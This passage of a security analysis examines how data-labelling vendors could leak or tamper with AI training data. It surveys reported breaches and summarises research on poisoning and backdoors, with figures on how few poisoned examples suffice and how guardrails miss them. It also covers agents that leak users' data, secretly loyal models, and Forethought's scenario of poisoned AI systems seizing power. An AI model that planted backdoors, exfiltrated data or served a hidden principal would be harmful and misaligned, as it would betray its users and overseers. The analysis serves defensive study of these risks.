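Other vendors have exposed their clients' material without being hacked. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI kept instructions for projects with Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The reporters read thousands of pages across 85 documents, some of them marked confidential. Some files listed contractors' private email addresses and which contractors were suspected of cheating. In response, Scale AI turned off public sharing and said it was investigating.

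Anyone with the link could reportedly edit some of these documents as well as read them. This makes the lapse more serious for label integrity than many break-ins. A stranger who changed a sentence in the rating guidelines could have shifted the judgements of every annotator who followed them honestly. There is no sign that anybody did this. Google Docs normally keeps a history of edits, so Scale AI could have checked, but it has not published any findings.

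The vendor Surge AI had a similar leak. In July 2025 Business Insider found a spreadsheet, open to anyone with the link, that told contractors which websites they could and could not use when working on Anthropic's models. Anthropic said the vendor had drawn up the list without its involvement. Besides exposing a trade secret, the leak thus showed that a developer had not known about a rule that was shaping its own training data. Such a developer could just as easily miss an instruction that someone had tampered with.

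In 2022, MIT Technology Review revealed that annotators had leaked images they were hired to label. The robot maker iRobot had sent Scale AI pictures taken by test vacuum cleaners. Gig workers in Venezuela posted some of them in private online groups, including one of a woman on a toilet. The workers needed no stolen password because their job already gave them access to the pictures.

In Appen's 2020 breach, thieves took annotators' account details. The breach-tracking site Have I Been Pwned lists almost 5.9 million Appen users whose names, email addresses and scrambled passwords were later sold online. Scrambling makes passwords slow to recover, but short or reused ones are often recovered anyway. A buyer who recovered one could in principle have logged in as a trusted annotator and submitted labels, unless Appen reset the passwords first.

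In March 2026, the month of the Mercor breach, TELUS Digital confirmed unauthorised access to a limited number of its systems. Egyptians had filmed themselves for "Spoofy Doo" on the company's platform. The extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have taken close to a petabyte of data, about 250 times as much as Lapsus$ claimed to have taken from Mercor. But TELUS Digital also runs call centres for other companies, and much of the claimed data came from that business. There is no public evidence that the thieves took or changed AI training data.

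### From reading to writing

An incident at Fireworks AI in October 2026 shows how a theft can turn into tampering. Fireworks runs AI models in the cloud for other companies. It is not a data vendor, but like one, it has access to things that belong to its clients. Someone with valid Fireworks credentials opened clients' data stores, and secrets found there reportedly led to a tampered software extension.

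As in the Mercor breach, the intruder first got in with credentials that worked, but the stores held different contents. Unlike a stolen preference dataset, a stolen key can be used to log in to other systems, and its owner may have used it to publish software or load training data. If a vendor tells its clients that "the intruder only read files", the clients still need to know whether any of those files contained keys.

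There is no publicly known case of someone altering a model's training data through a data vendor. This is only mildly reassuring, because the thefts came to light largely because the thieves advertised them to make money or reporters found the documents publicly accessible. Someone who quietly changed labels would have no reason to announce it. No vendor in these cases has published the results of a search for altered data.

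| Case | Entry point | What outsiders could read | Could they have written anything? | Did anyone find or look for tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor, 2026 | Credentials stolen through LiteLLM | Contractors' data and some customer information; source code, if Lapsus$ is right | Unknown; depends on the stolen permissions | None reported; no public sign of a search |
| Scale AI documents, 2025 | Public links | Client instructions, contractors' details | Yes, reportedly, in some documents | None reported; no findings published |
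| Surge AI spreadsheet, 2025 | Public link | List of permitted and forbidden websites | Unknown | None reported |
| iRobot images at Scale AI, 2022 | Annotators' ordinary access | Pictures from inside homes | Yes, the labels they were paid to write | None reported; the concern was privacy |
| Appen, 2020 | Not established publicly | Names, email addresses, scrambled passwords | Possibly, by logging in as annotators | None reported |
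| TELUS Digital, 2026 | Not confirmed by the company | Unclear; mostly call-centre data, by the attackers' account | Unknown | None reported |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 (not a data vendor) | Valid supplier credentials | Clients' data stores, including secrets | Yes, reportedly, by using those secrets | Yes, reportedly, in a software extension |

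## What could someone who controls a vendor do to the training data?

Security guides already recognise that tampering could start at a data vendor. MITRE's *Data*, an entry in the American non-profit's catalogue of attacks on AI, warns that an adversary could poison a private dataset by changing the labels at an outside labelling service. *Development-time threats*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, also covers data that an attacker changes at the supplier before the buyer receives it. The possible damage depends on who the attacker is, because an annotator and a database administrator have very different powers over the same file.

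### Who can change what

The permissions that labelling platforms publish for each role are a reasonable guide to who could tamper with what. According to Encord's *Annotate project roles*, annotators can label items but cannot assign or export them. Team managers can also invite people, assign tasks and confirm finished labels, but only project administrators can switch the label scheme or export the results. On HumanSignal's platform, reviewers can change other people's annotations and managers have full control of the workspaces they look after, according to its *User roles and permissions*. iMerit, a data vendor with its own platform, has a role that can see and edit all data in all projects, according to its *User roles*. That role can also create API keys, which let a program use the platform without a person logging in.

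Firms set up their systems differently, but a typical arrangement on a vendor's own platform would look something like this:

| Who | What they can read | What they can change | How many items they reach | Which checks they sit above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Instructions and their own items | Their own answers | A tiny share of a large project | None |
| Team leader | The team's items and reviewers' comments | The team's answers, and how the team understands the instructions | The team's output | The first review, and comparisons within the team |
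| Subcontractor's manager | Everything the vendor sends to the firm | Staffing, local instructions, answers from any account the firm controls | The firm's whole share | All the subcontractor's checks, but not the vendor's |
| Vendor's platform engineer | Potentially every project, with its test questions and logs | Stored items, displayed instructions, statistics, delivery files | Potentially every client's data | All the vendor's checks, but not the developer's |
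| Outsider with stolen credentials | Whatever the account's owner can read | Whatever the owner can change | From one person's items to everything | The same as the owner, unless the login raises an alarm |
| Supplier of the vendor's software | Whatever the software can read | Whatever the software has permission to change | Potentially data at several vendors | Potentially all of them, at each vendor that runs the software |

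More than 6,400 people worked on NVIDIA's preference data, so the average annotator supplied less than 0.02 per cent of the ratings. By contrast, a single malicious software update could reach every vendor that installs it. The LiteLLM releases that led to the Mercor breach stole credentials. Nobody has reported that they altered data, but a program with write access could do both.

An engineer at the vendor loses most of these powers when the developer runs the platform. For example, Labelbox's *Workforce member permissions* explains that Labelbox's annotators see only their own team's labels when a client brings them into its project. In such a project, the vendor may have no database to edit or delivery file to rewrite, but it still recruits and briefs the annotators.

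### Why a vendor is worse than a dishonest annotator

Someone who controls the vendor also controls its checks on annotators' work, whereas a dishonest annotator has to get every false answer past those checks. The simplest way to exploit this is to change items after reviewers have approved them, because the record would still show the approval.

An attacker could also change the written instructions, as strangers could reportedly have done with some of Scale AI's documents. This would be harder to spot in the ratings, because honest annotators would all follow the same altered sentence and still agree with each other. A client who treats agreement as a sign of quality would see nothing wrong. But hundreds of people read the instructions, and one of them might ask about the change. The developer may also have its own copy to compare.

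The power to choose who gets which task makes collusion much easier. Suppose 30 of a project's 1,000 annotators are dishonest, and the platform sends each item to three people at random. The chance that all three are dishonest is

(30/1000) × (29/999) × (28/998) ≈ 0.000024

or about one item in 41,000. The conspirators could not choose which item it was, either. A manager who controls the assignments could send them any item they wanted.

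Many projects also contain hidden test questions, for which the vendor or developer already knows the right answer. Annotators who get too many of them wrong lose their place on the project. Someone who knows which questions these are can answer them correctly and cheat on the rest, so a high score would be weak evidence that the other labels are right. If the vendor wrote the test questions, its administrators can probably look them up. Test questions that the developer adds are safer, as long as nobody at the vendor can tell them apart from ordinary items.

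The vendor also calculates many of the statistics the developer receives, such as test scores and agreement rates, and could edit them. A developer that receives every individual rating can recalculate the agreement rate, but this only checks the vendor's arithmetic. If someone has changed the ratings, the recalculated rate will also be wrong.

### Damage, slants and backdoors

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) divide attacks on a model into sabotage, which makes it less capable, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They count ideological bias, backdoors and secret loyalties as subversion.

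General damage to a model takes a lot of access but little skill. For example, if an attacker reversed a random fifth of the preference labels, an answer that people preferred 88 per cent of the time would appear to win only about 73 per cent of the time. Under the formula that reward models use, its lead in reward score would shrink from two points to about one. The developer would probably notice, because the reward model would do badly on reliable test data, and the vendor might lose the contract. OWASP also considers sabotage relatively easy to detect because it affects ordinary inputs. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that states will attempt such sabotage until AI becomes central to weapons.

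To slant a dataset, an attacker needs influence over the items on one subject. Somebody who controls assignments could send every question about a disputed border to annotators from one side of it. The annotators' judgements would be sincere and unaltered, so the dataset would have label integrity and still be slanted. Banerjee and Aarne regard political bias as the easiest kind of subversion to find, since testers can keep asking the model about sensitive topics and the bias will keep appearing. But testers have to think of the topic first, so a slant towards one make of insulin pump could go unnoticed for a long time.

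An attacker who supplies written answers may be able to bias a model toward a subject without mentioning it. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes Phantom Transfer, an experiment in which researchers told a model to love the United Kingdom and had it answer general questions. They removed every overt reference to the country, then trained other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on the answers. Those models became pro-British too. An AI judge given an exact description of the attack could not filter out the harmful examples. A vendor that passes off machine-written answers as human work could deliver data like this, perhaps without knowing it.

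To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs to get the trigger into the prompts and the wanted behaviour into the answers. This is difficult with most preference data, because the developer usually supplies both the prompts and the answers. Demonstrations and graded tasks are easier targets, because annotators often write the whole item. An administrator could add a trigger to either kind of data, but a developer that kept its original prompts could spot the change.

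The trigger also has to appear when people use the model. An attacker can type it in or choose one that occurs naturally. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that adds security flaws only when the code seems to belong to an American organisation.

A vendor that labels examples for a safety filter could put a backdoor in the filter rather than in the main model. Anyone with the trigger could then get forbidden requests past the filter, even though the main model was sound. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to create such a backdoor, with so little effect on the filter's other behaviour that testers could miss it.

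### The argument about hidden loyalties

In *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately oriented it towards a particular party's interests and hidden this from its users and auditors. That party, called the principal, could be a state, a company or an executive.

The best-known argument for taking data poisoning seriously is in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In its scenario, an attacker poisons a model's training data so that the model secretly works for the attacker. The developer later hands almost all its AI research to this model, which gives its successors the same loyalty. Eventually all the company's most advanced systems share that loyalty, and they seize power for the attacker. Forethought thinks poisoning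 could become this dangerous once AI matches human experts at AI research.

Two versions use a password. In one, the password switches the loyalty on, and copies of the model pass the password to each other. In the other, the password removes the model's safety limits, and an insider uses the unrestricted model to help plant a loyalty in later models. Forethought considers the second version much less worrying but easier to carry out, and possibly much harder to defend against.

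*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that defences against backdoors will not be enough to stop secret loyalties. An attacker who plants a backdoor decides in advance what the model will do and when, whereas one who instils a loyalty sets a goal and leaves the model to work out when to act and what would help. Defenders may therefore have no fixed trigger to find. However, instilling a loyalty probably takes more training data, and there are a limited number of parties, or principals, that anyone would try to make a model loyal to. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests that testers could start with about 25 likely principals.

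A commenter on *How Secret Loyalty Differs* strongly disagreed about how much data an attacker would need. The commenter argued that a large model has already learned who the Chinese Communist Party is, what it wants and how a secret supporter would behave, so an attacker would only have to link that knowledge to a cue. The commenter cited an experiment in which training on a few harmless-looking biographical details made a model answer as Adolf Hitler under certain conditions. The author replied that the hard part is training a model to plan on somebody's behalf in unfamiliar situations, which is much harder than imitating a known character and could take many more examples.

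The best evidence on this comes from Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained three sizes of Qwen, an openly available Chinese model, to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful action that would benefit one politician. The training set contained about 60,000 conversations, including many in which the model should refuse. The trained models did this in about 70 per cent of suitable conversations, but almost never for a different politician. An ordinary backdoor, trained in the same way, worked nearly every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, which supports the view that loyalties need more data than ordinary backdoors. But the loyalty was narrow, and the experiment did not test whether a model could plan for its principal across many situations.

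Lamerton and Roger tried five standard techniques for catching a model's hidden loyalty to a politician, and none caught it when the testers did not know which politician the model favoured. Forethought had written a few months earlier, in January, that tests that only question the model could probably catch such a loyalty. When the testers did know the politician, the best result was still only 17 per cent, so a short list of those a model is likely to favour may be less helpful than it sounds.

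A vendor is nevertheless badly placed to plant a full loyalty. The poisoned conversations in this experiment openly encouraged violence, and an AI monitor that read samples of the training data could identify them, though less precisely when they were rarer. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that a loyalty has to survive later training, so an attacker would want to add it near the end, but the vendor does not choose when the developer uses its data. The vendor may see some of the model's answers during labelling, but it cannot inspect the model or try it on the developer's private tests.

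Most people who worry about secret loyalties in AI have attackers other than vendors in mind. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that attackers will wait until AI systems do the developer's research, then get one of those systems to instil the loyalty. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies leaders within AI projects as the greatest risk. A vendor seems better suited to planting a password that removes a model's safety limits than to instilling a loyalty, because the password is a backdoor. The attacker would still need someone inside the developer to use the password on its internal models.

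Rubrics might give a vendor more influence than its share of the data suggests. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* notes that an attacker who changed the written principles that shape a model's training might not need much poisoned data. Vendors don't usually control those principles, but they write rubrics, which a grader may apply to thousands of attempts. A dishonest rubric might therefore instil a preference with less effort than dishonest examples would, although this is a conjecture.

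### How a theft can help with later tampering

Someone who steals a vendor's guidelines and rubrics can learn what reviewers look for, what they reject and what a normal item looks like. Banerjee and Aarne similarly argue that attackers inside a developer could study its data filters and prepare examples to pass them. For the same reason, Forethought suggests that developers may need to limit who knows how their filters and audits work.

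Someone could tamper with training data using material that another person stole from a vendor. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that the alleged price of the stolen Mercor data was $1 million for non-exclusive use, so several buyers could have obtained copies. It also stresses that nobody outside knew how much of the stolen material was annotated data or information about clients' methods. If the gang really took experts' interview videos and identity documents, a buyer might find it easier to impersonate one of the experts and get work on a project.

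A buyer of the stolen material would still need some way to add or change training data, and the material goes out of date. A developer can make it outdated sooner by replacing its test questions and revising its rubrics after a breach, but only if the vendor tells it which ones the thief could read.

### One vendor, several developers

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that competition between AI companies somewhat reduces the risk. An attacker who corrupts one company's model probably won't have corrupted the others, so a government could give the same problem to Claude, Gemini and GPT and look for suspicious differences. The author would be more worried if one attacker could compromise every leading company.

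Shared vendors make that easier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make those three models, are all customers of Mercor. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that governments buy AI from several companies, but this does not help much if the attacker is at a data vendor that supplies them all.

One compromised engineer still could not easily corrupt all three models in the same way, because the projects use different data and sometimes run on the developers' own platforms, and each company trains its models differently. The attacker would have to succeed several times and could be caught each time. Ready-made datasets are riskier, because a vendor can sell the same poisoned file to many customers.

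Sharing a vendor could also help the developers. If one of them found tampered data and warned the others, they would know to check their own data from that vendor. Such a warning is less likely if developers keep their vendors secret.

### Reasons to think the threat is small

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, followed by insiders, who may be working for a state. They leave financially motivated groups off their list because ransomware and data theft pay more for less effort. This fits the known breaches at vendors, where the gangs wanted data to sell. Banerjee and Aarne also consider whether someone could bias a model's investment advice and profit from the trades, but conclude that it would be too unpredictable.

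Those attackers also have other options. Without access to a vendor, a pseudonymous security researcher called Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, and let users get around its safety limits. But Banerjee and Aarne point out that people who poison public data cannot control whether the developer keeps it. Somebody with deep access to the developer could instead replace the finished model with an altered one, which Forethought thinks could be much easier than sophisticated poisoning. A vendor is most useful to an attacker who cannot break into the developer but wants more control than the public web offers.

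The attacker would also have trouble knowing whether the plan had worked, because the developer may discard a batch, mix it with other data or override its effects with later training. Weekly deliveries would give the attacker more chances to tamper with the data, but would also give the developer more chances to notice.

It is less clear how much protection the developer's filters provide. Banerjee and Aarne suspect, without offering measurements, that developers check purchased data less carefully than web data because they underestimate the threat from insiders. The monitor in Lamerton and Roger's experiment was good at catching conversations that promoted violence, but the judge in Phantom Transfer failed to catch answers that looked innocent. A developer could therefore be fairly good at catching conspicuous attacks and still miss a slant, or a backdoor whose examples each look like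 competent work.

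## How much tampered data would it take, and would later training undo it?

Researchers have planted backdoors in many language models by poisoning part of the training data. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2024) was an influential early experiment on the kind of data that developers buy from vendors. They added a trigger to some prompts in a preference dataset and swapped the preferred and rejected answers, so that the trained model would obey harmful requests whenever the trigger appeared. They also found that it is hard to pass a backdoor through a reward model into the final language model, and later experiments have mostly found the same.

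### A fixed number or a fixed share?

Early studies expressed the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. If an attack's success depends on that percentage, a developer can protect itself by training on more data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

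They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, although they made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016 per cent of the largest's.

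This result is mainly about pre-training, which uses text from the web rather than from data vendors. But Souly and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on demonstrations of complying with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, and the attack's success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

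In the fine-tuning experiment, the extra clean data consisted of harmless instructions. For each poisoned example, the dataset always contained one example of the model refusing a harmful request. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the same poison would work against many thousands of refusals, which a developer's safety data might well include.

A near-constant number is plausible for a backdoor because clean data rarely contains the trigger, so it gives the model little reason to unlearn the response. An attacker who wants to change the model's general behaviour has a harder job, because every honest example on the subject pulls the other way. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out the mathematics for a simplified version of DPO, the method that trains a model directly on preference pairs. They proved that the number of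 labels an attacker must flip, n, is at least

n ≥ (G − ε) / 2β

Here G measures how strongly the honest data would pull on a model that already behaved as the attacker wanted. The attacker can leave a small part of that pull, ε, uncancelled. One flipped label can cancel at most 2β, where β is the DPO setting that controls how far training moves the model from its starting point.

Since G is a sum over all the pairs, doubling the dataset with more of the same kind of data roughly doubles G, and the minimum number of flips rises too. An attacker may need more flips than this minimum. Suppose G is 20 times the largest effect any one flip can have, and ε is zero. Twenty flips would be enough only if they all pushed in exactly the right direction. If their effects were at right angles to each other, a second result in the paper rules out any attack with fewer than 400 flips.

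Yang and colleagues tested their methods on sets of 50 and 401 real preference pairs, and made sure in advance that a successful attack existed. Their attacker could also calculate the effect of every flip, which requires the whole dataset and knowledge of the model, neither of which a subcontractor has. The theory still suggests that a large dataset protects better against a general slant than against a backdoor.

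### Demonstrations that improve the model

A developer might judge a vendor's data by whether it makes the model better. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, showed that poisoned data can pass this test. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, on three kinds of task. In the version closest to a dishonest vendor, the attacker supplied only the training data and left the benchmark, the standard test used to score the model, unchanged:

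| Task | Poisoned examples | What the trigger did | Success rate | Benchmark gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 1,000 of 20,000 (5%) | Made the model pick option A | 96–100% | 2–4 points |
| Judging the mood of tweets | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | Made it label texts about AI as negative | Almost 100% | 17–21 points |
| Harmless questions on sensitive topics | 266 of 13,300 (2%) | Made it refuse to help | 92–100% | 36–37 points |

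Wu and colleagues also tried versions in which the attacker controlled the benchmark. In all 30 combinations of model, task and version, the backdoor worked 82 to 100 per cent of the time and the benchmark score rose. When the attacker supplied the training data, 100 poisoned examples were enough to make the backdoor work at least 99 per cent of the time with Qwen on the tweets.

The clean examples produced the improvement when the benchmark had not been tampered with. For the exam questions and tweets, Wu and colleagues measured the gain against a model with no extra training, and the gain shrank as they added more poison. A developer might compare the batch with another vendor's clean data and notice that it was slightly worse. But a developer that only checked whether the score went up would have accepted all of these datasets. Wu and colleagues ran each combination once, so the exact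 percentages could change with another run.

They also tried a filter that removes unusually worded prompts. When set to discard no more than 5 per cent of the clean examples, it caught 2.8 per cent of the poisoned exam questions and none of the other poisoned examples. The poisoned prompts looked more ordinary than the clean ones.

### Agents that leak their users' data

Tampered data can do more harm in agents, which can take actions as well as write text. Developers train them partly on traces, which record what an agent saw and did at each step of a task. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) list outside vendors among the sources of such data. They trained open models to send a user's private information or goals to an attacker's server whenever a trigger appeared on a web page or in a tool's output.

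They started with about 4,000 clean examples for a customer-service agent in a simulated shop. Forty poisoned examples had no effect and 80 gave the backdoor a success rate of 1 per cent, but 100 raised it to 97 per cent. A developer testing how much poisoned data its model could tolerate might therefore see almost no effect until just before the backdoor started working.

For a web-browsing agent with 45,000 training examples, 225 poisoned examples were the fewest that had any effect, and 454 produced a success rate of 99 per cent. The two tasks differed in both the number and the percentage of poisoned examples needed. The difference could be due to the tasks themselves, the triggers, the models or the dataset sizes.

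The poisoned agents did about as well as agents trained on clean data at both tasks. A backdoor that sent the browsing agent to the attacker's website worked 69 per cent of the time, but the agent then completed only 5 per cent of its tasks. A developer would notice this if its tests happened to contain the trigger.

Boisvert and colleagues also tried an attack that needs no access to the training data. Developers often have a strong "teacher" model carry out tasks, then train a smaller model on its traces. The researchers hid instructions in the web pages and tool outputs that the teacher saw. The teacher sometimes followed them, and training on its traces made the smaller model do the same. The attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time in the shop, with 200 poisoned examples, and 92 per cent of the time on the web, with 1,242 out of about 54,000. Before this training, the same hidden instructions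 had worked on the smaller models only 17 and 41 per cent of the time.

This attack is relevant to vendors that sell environments for training agents. An intruder who could change one tool in such an environment might poison data that the vendor's staff never touched, and a review of the annotators' accounts would find nothing suspicious.

#### The guardrail models

Boisvert and colleagues then gave the poisoned data to four guardrail models, AI systems that screen text for harmful content. Each caught fewer than 8 per cent of the examples that the researchers had edited directly. The guardrail that caught the most poisoned examples in the shop data also flagged 52 per cent of the clean ones, because ordinary customer-service records contain addresses and card details.

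The results were better for the web traces containing hidden instructions. AprielGuard, one of the four, caught 69 per cent of them with no false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because more than 370 poisoned examples would remain and 225 had been enough to create a backdoor. However, the 225 figure came from the directly edited data, and the backdoor had only just started to work at that point. They did not report training a model on the filtered data, so AprielGuard may have been more useful than their calculation suggests.

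In the shop, by contrast, filtering with the best detector of hidden instructions would have removed 21 per cent of the poisoned examples and half the clean ones.

### Preference data gives less consistent results

*GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker with roughly the powers of an annotator, who can alter a small part of the preference data but not the training process. The backdoor's trigger was an angry tone combined with a violent request, so an angry user could set it off by accident.

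On Llama-3.1-8B, poisoning 1 per cent of the preference data led to harmful answers in 72 per cent of tests with angry wording the model had not seen in training. Poisoning 10 per cent raised this to 86 per cent. Rando and Tramèr's older trigger reached 71 and 87 per cent with its exact wording, but was much less reliable with other angry phrases.

These models gave harmful answers to about a quarter of the test prompts even without a trigger, so they are a poor substitute for a commercial model with strong safety training. The researchers also chose their training settings using runs that contained Rando and Tramèr's attack, and a vendor could not choose a developer's settings this way.

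Dutta and colleagues tried six existing defences on a smaller Llama model trained on data that was 10 per cent poisoned. The most effective, which merged the model with others, reduced the attack's success rate on new angry phrases from 76 to 53 per cent. None of the others brought it below 70 per cent.

Wu and colleagues got much weaker results from preference data. They poisoned 10 per cent of the pairs to make two models criticise AI whenever the subject came up. After DPO, one model did so 30 per cent of the time and the other 7 per cent. Both had learned to rank the critical answer higher in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but they seldom wrote such an answer when given a new prompt.

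The difference has at least two possible explanations. Dutta and colleagues poisoned the data for both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, while Wu and colleagues started with models that had already been through clean fine-tuning. Removing a refusal may also be easier than teaching a new behaviour, since a model can usually answer a harmful question before safety training teaches it to refuse. Neither paper's experiments distinguish between these explanations, but the next experiment casts some doubt on the first, because flipped pairs alone could plant a backdoor through DPO after clean fine-tuning.

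### When later training works, and when it doesn't

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, followed backdoors through several stages of post-training in Llama-3 8B and in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their fine-tuning set contained 20,000 ordinary demonstrations and 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests. They poisoned only the refusal examples, by adding a trigger phrase to the prompt and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer.

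The paper's percentages are shares of the 4,500 refusals, so poisoning 0.5 per cent means about 22 examples, or less than 0.1 per cent of the whole fine-tuning set. With 2 per cent (90 examples) poisoned, the models complied with more than 90 per cent of harmful requests containing the trigger.

The researchers then trained the models on public preference data about harmlessness. When this data was clean, the success rate fell to nearly zero, both with DPO and with policy optimisation using a reward model. A developer that tested the model at this point would have concluded that later training had solved the problem.

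The outcome changed when the researchers also put the trigger into some of the preference data and flipped those pairs. These are the results for the smallest Qwen model after DPO:

| Refusals poisoned | Preference pairs flipped | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% (180 examples) | None | 0% |
| 2% (90 examples) | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% (about 22 examples) | 1% | 100% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
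| None | 2% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker does better by splitting a fixed budget of 1.5 per cent between the two stages. But the percentages for the two stages refer to different datasets, so the same total percentage can mean a different number of examples. Sanderson and colleagues don't state how many preference pairs they used, so readers can't use the paper to compare the two strategies by number of examples.

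They also argue that clean preference training deactivated the original backdoor without removing it. The DPO results are weak evidence for this, because flipped pairs alone worked almost as well as flipped pairs combined with poisoned refusals. The reward-model results are stronger evidence. Flipping 5 per cent of the pairs did almost nothing by itself, and poisoned refusals followed by a clean reward model also failed, but using both kinds of poisoned data restored the backdoor in the larger models. The attack failed on the smallest Qwen model even with 10 per cent of the pairs flipped.

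This revival depends on using the same trigger in both datasets. When the researchers used different triggers, as two unrelated attackers might, the later attack dominated and the earlier one gained little or nothing. The main danger is therefore one attacker with access to both kinds of data, such as someone at a vendor that sells demonstrations and preference pairs. Buying the two kinds from separate vendors would make the attack harder to coordinate, provided the vendors don't share a subcontractor.

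An extra round of clean training also helped. In a three-stage test, clean DPO suppressed the backdoor that came from the refusals so well that a poisoned reward model could no longer revive it. But a backdoor that the attacker planted during DPO survived into the next stage. Poison that enters late may therefore be more dangerous, partly because less training remains to weaken it.

#### Why clean training failed for agents

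Boisvert and colleagues got the opposite result. They started with heavily poisoned agents (half the shop data or a quarter of the web data was bad) and fine-tuned them on thousands of clean examples. The backdoor still worked more than 90 per cent of the time in the customer-service agents and every time in the web agents.

They also tried reinforcement learning on a shop agent whose training data was 5 per cent poisoned, rewarding it for completing tasks from a clean set of 200. After three rounds, its success rate on ordinary tasks had risen from 35 to 45 per cent, while the backdoor's success rate had fallen only from 99.7 to 99.6 per cent.

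The kind of clean training probably explains much of the contrast, although these agents had also received far more poisoned data than Sanderson's models. Preference data about harmlessness teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which is the opposite of what Sanderson's backdoor taught. The shop tasks did not discourage leaking data, because the agent never leaked any without the trigger and the reward measured only whether it finished the task. Later training is therefore more likely to remove a backdoor if it discourages the same behaviour, and a developer cannot count on that for a backdoor it hasn't imagined.

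Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued pre-training it on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier training data. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

#### Dishonest tasks and graders

Sanderson and colleagues point out that when an automatic grader scores answers by a fixed rule in reinforcement learning, an attacker has no purchased preference labels to flip. However, a vendor may have written the grader and could have rigged it.

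The experiments described here do not measure that risk. Boisvert and colleagues used an honest reward in their reinforcement learning test and checked only whether an existing backdoor survived. Sanderson and colleagues cite work in which attackers poisoned this kind of training, but those attackers controlled some of the computers that generated the answers rather than writing a grader. An attacker might need far fewer dishonest graders than dishonest demonstrations, since each grader scores many attempts, but these experiments don't show how many.

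### A subcontractor with 1,500 pairs

Suppose a developer buys 100,000 preference pairs. One vendor supplies 30 per cent of them, and a subcontractor produces 5 per cent of that vendor's share:

100,000 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 1,500 pairs

The subcontractor controls 1.5 per cent of the total. Experiments differ on whether that would be enough for a backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues achieved a success rate of 92.8 per cent with the same percentage, using flipped pairs alone, and Dutta and colleagues used only 1 per cent. But 10 per cent had only a modest effect in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. Tampering with 5 per cent also failed to produce a backdoor through a reward model without help from poisoned demonstrations.

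There is no reason to expect a preference pair to have the same effect as one of the 250 documents in the study by Souly and colleagues. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens each and taught the model directly what to write, while a preference pair shows the model which of two answers to favour. Although 1,500 is six times 250, the absolute numbers therefore don't necessarily make the developer's position even worse.

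The comparison also assumes that the subcontractor can do what the researchers did. Sanderson and colleagues reversed the choices and also added their trigger to the prompts. A subcontractor that changed the prompts would risk detection if the developer still has the originals. It could instead choose a trigger topic that already appears in some prompts, but perhaps only a few dozen of its 1,500 pairs would contain it.

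Collecting several ratings for each pair can further reduce the subcontractor's influence. If it provides one of three ratings for each pair, it may decide the outcome of only a few, but if its staff provide all three, it controls all 1,500. So a developer needs to know who rated each pair, as well as how many ratings each firm supplied.

A cautious attacker probably wouldn't corrupt every available pair, since reviewers might notice. Flipping one in ten would produce 150 bad pairs, or 0.15 per cent of the total, which is less than a third of the lowest preference rate in the table above. But if the same subcontractor also wrote demonstrations, about two dozen poisoned refusals might partly compensate for the lower rate.

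For general sabotage, 1,500 pairs would achieve very little. If the subcontractor reversed all of them at random, the labels would still favour an answer about 87 per cent of the time when people actually prefer it 88 per cent of the time.

A slant on one subject depends instead on the subcontractor's share of the data on that subject, which can be large because vendors often divide work by language or expertise. If the 100,000 pairs included only 2,000 in Swahili and the subcontractor had rated 1,500 of those, it would control three-quarters of the Swahili data. The model might also learn from the pairs in other languages, but the subcontractor's 1.5 per cent share of all the pairs would badly understate its influence.

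### From small open models to frontier models

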